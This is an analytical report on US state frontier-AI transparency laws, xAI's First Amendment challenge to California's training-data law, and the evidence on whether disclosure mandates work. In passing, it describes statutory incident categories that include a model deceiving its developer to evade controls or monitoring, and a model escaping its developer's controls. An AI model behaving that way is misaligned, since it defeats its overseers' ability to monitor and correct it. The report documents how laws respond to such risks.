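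Once a developer has published its framework, however, it must follow that framework or risk a state penalty. SB 53 therefore regulates conduct as well as speech. It also gives a cautious company a reason to keep its promises vague. New York's version seems to discourage vagueness by requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

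Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer, large or not, has to give:

- its website address
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

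Large frontier developers must add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments done under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. The law does not prescribe particular tests, so what these summaries contain depends partly on the company's own testing policy. A developer can include all this in a system card or model card, the document AI companies often publish with a new model.

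A company does not have to publish a transparency report about a model that it uses only internally or shares with outsiders mainly so that they can test it. The state learns about the risks of internal use through a separate, confidential channel.

### What developers report to the state

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

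All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

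Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before any harm occurs. If a foreign government copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the law would not by itself require the developer to tell the state.

The office's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the event involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

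California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor an annual report that combines and anonymizes information on incidents.

### False statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks, either. These bans could apply to a blog post or an interview as well as to the documents the law requires. They do not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

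A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois also cover only large frontier developers.

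### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed an amendment making those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to SB 53, so descriptions of the act written in 2025 may be out of date.

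The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's law in its thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and the contents of its transparency report. But developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. A second or later violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million.

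Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the past five years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

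New York's requirements could grow without a new statute. The office can make rules to carry out the act and may consider further reporting or publication duties, such as disclosing what happened after an incident.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its 72-hour deadline, ownership disclosures and maximum penalties resemble New York's, although Illinois requires developers to renew their disclosure statements every year. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Large frontier developers must also make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable.

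The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual audit. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules. Those rules require a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor will also check whether it does. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings.

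The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the rules, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings, so it may have to publish the auditor's criticism of its own conduct.

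OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, but several industry groups opposed the audits. According to Akerman, TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Akerman also notes that AI safety auditing has no widely recognized certification standards yet.

Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says most of the Illinois act's provisions take effect in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements later. The act sets no separate start date for the transparency report, so developers apparently have to summarize assessments made under their frameworks a year before Illinois requires them to have a framework. This may not matter much in practice, because a large frontier developer should already have a framework for California.

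### Facts, policies and judgments

The table sorts the required disclosures into facts, policies and judgments. The statutes do not use these categories, but courts have cared about the differences in other compelled-speech cases. A fact is something that exists or has happened, a policy is something the company has decided to do, and a judgment is a conclusion about risk or a reason for a choice. Duties apply in all three states unless otherwise noted.

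| Item | Who receives it | Fact, policy or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Website, contact method, release date, languages and output types | The public | Fact |
| Intended uses and restrictions on use | The public | Policy |
| Safety framework | The public | Policy |
| Justification for a material change to the framework | The public | Judgment |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public | Fact and judgment |
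| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The public | Fact |
| Other steps taken to follow the framework | The public | Fact |
| Description of redactions and the reasons for them | The public | Fact and judgment |
| Critical safety incident report | State officials | Fact and judgment |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | State officials | Mostly judgment |
| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts (New York and Illinois) | State officials, who publish a list of filers | Fact |
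| Audit report and summary (Illinois, from 2028) | The public and state officials | Fact, and the auditor's judgment |
| Notice of whistleblower rights (California and Illinois) | Employees who work on safety incidents | Fact about the law |

The summaries of risk assessments are the hardest to classify as fact or judgment. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. It could report that the model answered 70 of 100 test questions correctly, which is a fact. It could report that this score is below the threshold in its framework, which is also a fact, but it depends on where the developer set the threshold. Or it could conclude that the model poses little risk of a biological attack, which is a judgment. The statutes require "summaries" of the assessments and results but do not specify which of these statements a summary must contain.

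Incident reports mix facts and judgments too. The date of an incident is a fact, but a developer that reports a deceptive model has to conclude that the model was trying to get around its controls and that the risk has materially increased. Engineers looking at the same logs could disagree about either conclusion.

### Proposals in Congress

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, would require disclosures about a wider range of subjects than the state laws do. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 26 March 2026. LegisLetter's June bill summary, *H.R. 8094*, lists the latest action as a referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day.

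The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) one year to write the rules. Companies would have to disclose the sources, size and composition of their training data, which California already addresses in a separate law, AB 2013. They would also have to disclose the computing power they used, each model's intended purposes and "foreseen limitations or risks", and its performance on standard tests. The test information would include the precautions for handling higher-risk questions on twelve subjects, among them medicine, weapons, elections, policing and hiring.

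A company could fall under the bill without reaching 10^26 operations, for example if its model has more than 10 million monthly users. The bill has no revenue threshold, but it exempts fully open-source models. Companies could redact information for security reasons or to comply with federal law, but unlike the state laws, the bill does not list trade secrets as a ground for redaction. It contains no clause overriding state laws.

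Anthropic's draft bill relies more on outside evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026 and that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the company had been promoting its proposals since June. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. The warning would come from the evaluator rather than the developer, although developers could pay for the evaluations.

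Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

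Safety advocates criticized the draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. The draft would also override some state AI laws. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

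### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

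An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and neither can a federal agency by listing it. The administration can sue states or put financial pressure on them. Shortly before Pritzker signed SB 315, Akerman reported that Commerce officials had raised the possibility of withholding federal broadband money from states that regulate AI.

The federal government also joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado over a law requiring AI developers to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". xAI argued that the law forced developers to take sides on which kinds of discrimination are acceptable. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect and passed a narrower one, so the case produced no ruling that would help or hurt the frontier laws. Akerman doubts that the lawsuit was decisive in the repeal, because Colorado's governor had reservations about the law from the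 start and industry had lobbied against it for years.

Other states continued to legislate after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and in 2026 the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0. A developer can comply with SB 315 by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but those rules would have to include independent audits.

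## How has the first free-speech challenge to an AI disclosure law fared?

On 29 December 2025, three days before California's AI training-data law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block it. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, though he thought the company might eventually win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. No decision had been reported by early December.

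The law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), covers training data rather than safety. But most of what it requires companies to disclose is plain fact about how they made their products, which makes the law easier for a state to defend. If California cannot require those facts, it will have trouble requiring developers to disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk.

### What AB 2013 makes developers publish

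AB 2013 applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or for money, if the system came out in 2022 or later. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for revenue or computing power. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, covering at least twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints the list from Bernal's order. The topics fall into four groups:

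- where the data came from: their sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected and first used them
- what the data consist of: roughly how many data points, of what types, and whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates for the purpose
- whether the data include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent
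- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them

The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and national-security systems available only to federal bodies.

AB2013 does not specify how detailed a summary must be. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted in January that the attorney general had issued no guidance and would probably have to enforce the law through California's general unfair-competition statute. OpenAI and Anthropic posted fairly general summaries and did not sue. xAI also posted a limited disclosure, but feared that California would find it insufficient.

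Training data can matter for safety too. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), contends that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against people using a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this. They might not be able to tell under AB 2013 either, since a developer could report that it "filtered the data for safety" without naming what it removed.

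### xAI's case for strict scrutiny

xAI set out its speech claim in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argued first that AB 2013 is based on content, because the state tells a company what to speak about. Besides the pregnancy-center and *X Corp.* decisions, it relied on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had ordered professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had actually gone to charity. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the requirement down, even though the share was a plain fact.

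In *Riley*, a useful precedent for xAI, the Court gave a fundraiser's appeal full protection because the request for money was inseparable from advocacy for a cause. A dataset summary is not part of such an appeal, so the comparison works only if the summary falls outside commercial speech for some other reason.

xAI also accused California of favoring some viewpoints over others. The exemptions, in its view, treat training data for security, aviation and defense as important enough to keep secret, but not data for creative writing. A legislative analysis had also predicted that disclosure would help "identify and mitigate biases". Because a model learns from its data, xAI reasoned, California was indirectly trying to change what xAI's models say.

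Sokhansanj finds the argument about exemptions weak, and exempting an autopilot does not obviously favor anyone's opinion. The argument about bias is more serious, since a state may not pressure speakers to adopt its idea of balance. But AB 2013 does not require a developer to report on bias or address it.

xAI argued that the law would fail even under a milder test because it does not help consumers. In its view, people judge a model by how well it works, and only competitors could use details about datasets. xAI said that reports by developers or outside testers would be "far more useful", and that it already publishes test results in its model cards. This argument may later be used against AI companies. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them, which is closer to the information xAI called useful, so a state defending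 that law could quote xAI's motion.

xAI devoted more of its motion to a property claim than to speech. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and xAI said that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets, which lose their value when published. It also called AB 2013 too vague, since a "high-level summary" might mean 100 words or 100 pages. These two claims threaten safety laws less than the speech claim does. Unlike AB 2013, SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. It also does not require them to describe their datasets, so a ruling that "dataset" is too vague would have little effect on it.

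### Judge Bernal's ruling, step by step

Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He first considered whether the required disclosures were commercial speech, following *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision on Oregon drug prices. Under *Stolfi*, a required disclosure can be commercial speech without proposing a sale if it gives people information about actual or potential transactions. Bernal thought AB 2013 did "precisely" this, because the summaries could help people decide which AI models to use or rely on.

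The main obstacle was *X Corp.*, in which the Ninth Circuit had held that social media companies' reports on hate speech and misinformation were not commercial speech. Bernal distinguished that case, as the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) points out in a friend-of-the-court brief. He saw nothing political in a consumer wanting to know, for example, whether a model had learned from medical data, to judge its reliability. He accepted that some people might avoid a model because they thought its data politically slanted, but considered them entitled to do so. He also gave little weight to xAI's evidence of a political motive, because the phrase it had quoted about biased data came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from a legislator or the bill's text.

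The distinction is convincing for most of the twelve topics, but less so for the two about purpose. In *X Corp.* the judges objected that a company would have to reveal its "opinions about and reasons for" its policies. If a developer removed posts it considered hateful before training a model, and had to explain that decision in detail, it would reveal much the same opinion that *X Corp.* protected. The nonprofit argues in its brief that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true of deleting duplicates and broken files, but not of every decision about political or offensive material. A developer can probably avoid this problem by describing its purpose in general terms, if California accepts that.

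After deciding that the speech was commercial, Bernal wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the disclosures purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy most of the *Zauderer* test. He applied *Central Hudson* instead because the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and a dataset summary was even further from that setting.

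This looks like the weakest step in the ruling. Trial judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit, which held in the Berkeley cell-phone case that *Zauderer* can apply even when the state is not preventing deception. The error, if it was one, did not harm the state, because AB 2013 passed the harder test for the time being.

The law narrowly survived xAI's request for an injunction. Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. But he thought later evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions, or that the law goes further than transparency requires. He also noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and left open whether California had stronger reasons. xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning,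 but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win.

xAI lost partly because it had argued in the abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals". On the property claim, Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that he accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets in theory, but that xAI's abstract approach had kept him from ruling for it. The company may be able to repair this at trial by showing the judge particular datasets in confidence.

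Bernal's ruling also has a problem with the burden of proof. Under *Central Hudson*, the state must justify its law. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to preliminary injunctions in its 2022 acrylamide decision, so once a company makes a plausible claim that a law infringes its speech, the government must justify the law. Bernal instead treated the lack of information as a reason to rule against xAI. If the appeals judges think he put the burden on the wrong side, they could send the case back to him without deciding whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

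### The appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March. Nine days later, in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), it urged the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*, the decision on which Bernal had relied. The company complained that *Stolfi* sets no limit, because buyers may want to know almost anything, such as how Hermès prices its handbags or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. This is essentially the worry that Kavanaugh had raised in the meat-label case, and the Ninth Circuit has not fully answered it.

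In the same brief, xAI cited the conflict-minerals ruling to argue that *Zauderer* covers only the correction of misleading advertising. This misreads the ruling, in which Judge Randolph limited *Zauderer* to advertisements and point-of-sale labels, whether misleading or not. That limit would still have helped xAI, because a summary on a developer's website is neither an advertisement nor a point-of-sale label.

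xAI filed its suit against Colorado's AI Act on 9 April, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. Besides its rules against algorithmic discrimination, that law would have required developers of high-risk systems to publish a statement on how they managed the risk of such discrimination. The statement would have been harder to defend than a dataset summary, because it concerned the handling of a future risk on a politically divisive subject. Colorado repealed the law before any court ruled on the point.

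*X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, May 2026) reported that xAI called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" in the California appeal. xAI's arguments were mostly about how to classify the speech. It said that commercial speech only proposes a transaction, that it had no economic motive to publish the summaries, and that *Stolfi* was about reports to a government agency rather than to the public. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI no longer claimed that the disclosures were controversial or nonfactual.

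The point about *Stolfi* has limited force because Oregon's agency publishes the information it receives, except for trade secrets, so the public sees much of it either way. On motive, the nonprofit notes in its brief that a food company has no economic reason to mention saturated fat either.

California's attorney general replied in July that facts that help consumers choose a model are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that California and the nonprofit both asked for *Zauderer*'s lenient test.

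Twenty-eight scholars and civil society groups joined the nonprofit's brief. They compared the summaries to ingredient labels and noted that xAI's lawyer, while arguing at the February hearing that training data were trade secrets, had likened the data to ingredients. They also said the summaries differ from California's cancer warnings because developers write the summaries themselves and can add any explanation they like. The ingredient comparison works well on the speech claim but is less helpful on the property claim. In 2002 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, blocked a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients, because it took their trade secrets.

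The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supported California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) calls for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and finds no sign that AB 2013 unduly burdens xAI's speech. The institute wants people to have this information "as both consumers and citizens". Appealing to people's needs as citizens is risky for a state, because the more a disclosure serves public debate rather than a choice among products, the more easily a company can argue that it is not commercial speech.

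A group of AI researchers, together with CAIDP and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, gave the judges a more technical reason for disclosure. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports their warning that secret training data can conceal "benchmark contamination". This occurs when a model's training data include the questions, and perhaps the answers, of a test later used to judge it, which inflates its score. Readers may therefore need to know something about training data before they can trust a published test result, including one about safety.

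Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the argument on 18 November.

### Whether the climate-disclosure ruling helps either side

The Ninth Circuit had issued its climate-disclosure ruling nine days earlier, and a panel must normally follow it. The ruling helps California on the main question. The judges accepted company-wide emissions reports as commercial speech, and a dataset summary is more closely linked to a transaction because it describes a particular product that people are deciding whether to use. xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech is hard to reconcile with that ruling.

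xAI's best material is the part of the ruling about suppliers' and customers' emissions, which the judges did not regard as commercial speech. Other people also created most of the data that AI developers use. A company that has copied billions of web pages cannot check who owns each one or whether it contains personal information.

But the comparison is imperfect, because a developer chooses and copies its training data itself, whereas a furniture maker does not run the sawmill whose emissions it has to report. AB 2013 also accepts ranges and estimates for the size of datasets. For copyrighted or personal material, a developer has to disclose only whether the data include any, and the developer of a large model can usually answer yes without counting.

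The climate-risk reporting requirement failed because it called for predictions and judgments, and AB 2013 requires no predictions. xAI could cite that part of the ruling against the two topics about purpose, but hardly against the rest. The ruling doesn't fully support California either, because the court left open whether *Zauderer*'s lenient test governs reports of this kind.

### Three possible outcomes

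The judges could uphold Bernal's decision on narrow grounds, for instance because xAI offered too little evidence. That would leave AB 2013 in force and settle almost nothing about safety laws. If they decide which free-speech test applies, that choice may affect safety laws more than which side wins.

Under *Zauderer*, California should win easily, because xAI has stopped disputing that the summaries are factual and uncontroversial. If it does, a requirement to publish whether a developer ran a named safety test, and what score the model got, would look fairly secure. But the ruling would not necessarily protect a requirement to publish conclusions about how dangerous a model is, because xAI's case does not test whether a state can compel them.

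Under *Central Hudson*, AB 2013 would probably stay in force while both sides gather evidence for trial. States could still require factual safety disclosures, but they would have to defend each one with evidence of what it achieves. A safety law would have a stronger justification than AB 2013, because preventing mass deaths is a weightier interest than informing shoppers. But it would be harder to defend if the state had to show that publication reduces the danger as well as informing people about it. Transformer notes that even this intermediate test gives companies a stronger basis to sue, and lawsuits can delay a law while models improve.

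A ruling that applies **strict scrutiny** could be narrow or broad. If the judges objected only to the topics about purpose, or to something else specific to AB 2013, safety laws that require plain test results would be little affected, though their requirements to justify a policy change would be more open to challenge. If the court held that commercial speech means only an offer to do business, nearly every public disclosure in SB 53 would face strict scrutiny. The state would have a compelling interest in preventing catastrophe, but a developer could argue that officials could test models themselves or collect the information confidentially.

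Transformer warns that a broad ruling could also threaten the laws of New York and Illinois. The ruling's direct effect would be smaller, because Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind courts in those states and xAI's free-speech claim challenges AB 2013 only as applied to xAI. Other developers could still use the precedent against SB 53, and judges elsewhere might find it persuasive.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the coalition's brief supporting AB 2013, told Transformer that xAI's chances of winning were "probably pretty low". MacKenzie is not neutral, but precedent supports that assessment. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel cannot adopt xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech without contradicting *Stolfi* and the climate-disclosure ruling. Departing from those decisions would normally take a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges or the Supreme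 Court.

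## What must the government prove about the purpose and effect of a disclosure rule?

A required statement can be true, factual and commercial and still violate the First Amendment, because the government must also show what the statement is for and that it does some good. A judge blocked New Mexico's required PFAS symbol, which only identified an ingredient, because it lacked a "reasonable fit" with the state's goals.

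Under intermediate scrutiny, courts often apply a standard from *Edenfield v. Fane*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about accountants who solicited clients. The government must show that its rule will "in fact alleviate" a harm "to a material degree", as the D.C. Circuit quoted the standard in the conflict-minerals ruling. A hypothetical problem is not enough even under the more lenient *Zauderer* review, and California lost on this point in the pregnancy-center case.

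The government does not always need statistics. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) pointed out in a brief supporting California's climate laws that the Supreme Court has let states rely on anecdotes and common sense. Such evidence works best when the purpose is modest, as with a meat label that only informs shoppers. A state must prove much more if it says publication will help prevent a disaster.

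### Four purposes a state could give

| Purpose | How courts have treated it | Difficulty for AI safety disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing deception | Accepted in *Zauderer*; unproven in the climate case | The state needs examples of misleading safety claims |
| Informing buyers and investors | Accepted for a company's own emissions, and for meat labels in combination with other reasons | A catastrophe would mostly harm people who bought nothing |
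| Protecting the public from severe harm | Accepted for greenhouse gases and the war in the Congo | The state may have to show that publication reduces the harm |
| Helping the government respond | One of the reasons accepted for meat labels, which help in outbreaks of illness | Officials may not need the information to be public |

Preventing deception is the most established purpose, but California could not prove it in the climate case. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, the trial judge was unpersuaded because the state had not shown that a "substantial majority" of covered companies made misleading claims. The group thought this standard was too demanding, since a problem can be real without being pervasive. It cited a 2022 survey in which 72 percent of executives at North American companies said their own company had exaggerated its environmental record. The Ninth Circuit still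 found the deception interest unproven. The same standard might be easier to meet for AI, because only about a dozen companies are large frontier developers, so a few well-documented cases would involve a large share of them.

States often say that their disclosure rules are meant to inform people, and companies answer that curiosity is not a good enough reason to compel speech. The business groups made this argument about investors, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph*, they argued that merely providing information is not a substantial government interest.

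The objection has force because the state's argument is circular. As Kavanaugh argued in the meat-label case, every disclosure law informs someone. To avoid the circularity, the state has to name a decision that the information would improve. California did so for emissions by arguing that investors cannot price a risk they do not know about. In the AI training-data case, it told the Ninth Circuit that transparency to the public is itself "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That is closer to the circular argument, although the state also argues that the information helps people choose a model.

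It is harder to identify a buyer's decision that disclosures about catastrophic risk would inform. A hospital choosing a model would want to know how often it makes medical errors. The risk that the model could help someone make a biological weapon matters just as much to people who never use it, and a buyer has little selfish reason to pay more for a safer one. Investors have a better reason to care, because a disaster could ruin the developer. But a state that justified the law only by the interests of buyers and investors would leave out its main reason for passing it.

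Protecting the public from severe harm is the most important purpose, but it also requires the government to prove the most steps. Someone has to read the disclosure and pressure the developer to change its behavior, or the developer has to change in anticipation, and the change must then make a catastrophe less likely. Helping the government respond requires proving fewer steps, since an emergency office can act on an incident report as soon as it arrives.

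A state can give several purposes for a disclosure rule, but it should be consistent about them. California needed only two of its three to defend the reporting of companies' own emissions. In another heading of its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accuses California of having previously disclaimed emissions reduction as a justification. States may be tempted to disclaim such a purpose because companies also argue that a disclosure law really regulates conduct, which federal law might override. A state that answers "we only want to inform people" will find it awkward to argue later that the law changes what companies do.

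### Violence in the Congo

The conflict-minerals rule shows how hard it can be to achieve a distant purpose. In 2015, Judge Randolph called the rule's benefit unproven. Congress had told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to assess the rule, and GAO published its final report in October 2024.

GAO used records of violent events in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo from July 2004 to December 2022. It compared territories that the rule was likely to affect most with those it was likely to affect less. It controlled for mineral prices, rainfall, past and nearby violence, lasting differences between territories, and events that affected the whole region in a given month.

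The analysis found no evidence that the rule had reduced the occurrence or number of violent events. It found that the rule was associated with a spread of violence into territories with small, informal gold mines, but not into those with tin, tantalum or tungsten mines. Academic studies that GAO cites suggest that armed groups had a reason to fight over gold once they could no longer profit as easily from the other minerals. Gold is easy to melt and hard to trace, and most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule does not cover.

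One of those studies, from 2023, found that the Dodd-Frank Act roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016. It also found signs that miners had lost their jobs because of the act, which may have led some of them to join armed groups. The manufacturers had made the same argument to Randolph. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its results.

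GAO measured a weakened version of the rule, without the required phrase that the court struck down and, from 2017, with little threat of enforcement for the tracing duties. These results therefore do not show what the original rule would have done. Nobody has tested the effect of the phrase.

Experts also told GAO that they did not expect disclosure alone to reduce the violence much. Armed groups have other sources of money, including looting, kidnapping and taxes on crops. At one border crossing, the rebel group M23 collected an average of $27,000 a month from people leaving the country with goods.

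The rule did affect companies' supply chains. Industry representatives and other experts told GAO that it had encouraged companies to trace their minerals more carefully. United Nations investigators found that armed groups had fewer opportunities to profit from tin, tantalum and tungsten as tracing spread to more mines. But an estimated 62 percent of companies that did the full tracing in 2023 reported that they could not determine where their minerals came from. Smuggled coltan, the ore of tantalum, still reaches consumer products despite companies' checks, according to allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026). The article republished findings by Global Witness, a campaign group that had supported the rule in court.

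Companies changed their own practices, and this partly changed who profited at some mines, but violence did not fall.

### Emissions from factories and power plants

Emissions disclosure has a better record, probably because a company controls its own emissions. According to WilmerHale, the Ninth Circuit's climate-disclosure ruling credited studies showing that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. In its brief, the Environmental Defense Fund described research that found a reduction in the same range under a federal program.

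The program requires thousands of US industrial facilities to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar 2023) found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the data became public. According to Cox Today, a publication of Southern Methodist University's business school, the study compared US facilities with Canadian ones before and after the program began. Cox Today gives the decline as 7.0 percent.

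Facilities began reporting their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2010 and 2011, but the public could not see the data until 2012. This delay helped separate the effect of measuring emissions from that of disclosing them, and Tomar concluded that measurement alone did not seem to reduce emissions. Managers apparently used the published figures to compare their facilities with competitors', and cut emissions partly because they worried about future legislation.

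Other studies also link mandatory reporting to lower emissions. The Environmental Defense Fund cites one in which power plants covered by the program lowered their emissions by 7.1 percent. The decline was 10 percent at plants owned by publicly traded companies, which is consistent with pressure from shareholders. Two studies in the United Kingdom, where publicly traded companies must report their emissions, found that these companies cut emissions by more than comparable companies that did not have to report.

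This evidence supports only the kind of duty the researchers studied, which does not include reporting suppliers' and customers' emissions. The trial judge also doubted that climate-risk reports would reduce emissions, because the studies before him covered emissions figures or voluntary risk reports. The Environmental Defense Fund replied with a study in which US insurers cut their fossil-fuel investments by an average of 13.1 percent when required to answer a climate-risk survey. That study suggests that narrative reports can change behavior too, but the climate-risk reporting requirement failed strict scrutiny on appeal.

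### What can a state show about AI?

A study like Tomar's would be difficult to do for AI disclosure laws. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. More time will not solve the other problems. Tomar had thousands of facilities to compare, while SB 53's main duties cover about a dozen companies. Those companies sell the same models almost everywhere, so there is no equivalent of the Canadian factories. European Union rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, months before SB 53, so researchers would struggle to separate the effects of the two.

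Anyone can check whether a developer has posted a framework or a transparency report, and whether it covers the required topics. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them, and the state's first summary of them is not due until 2027.

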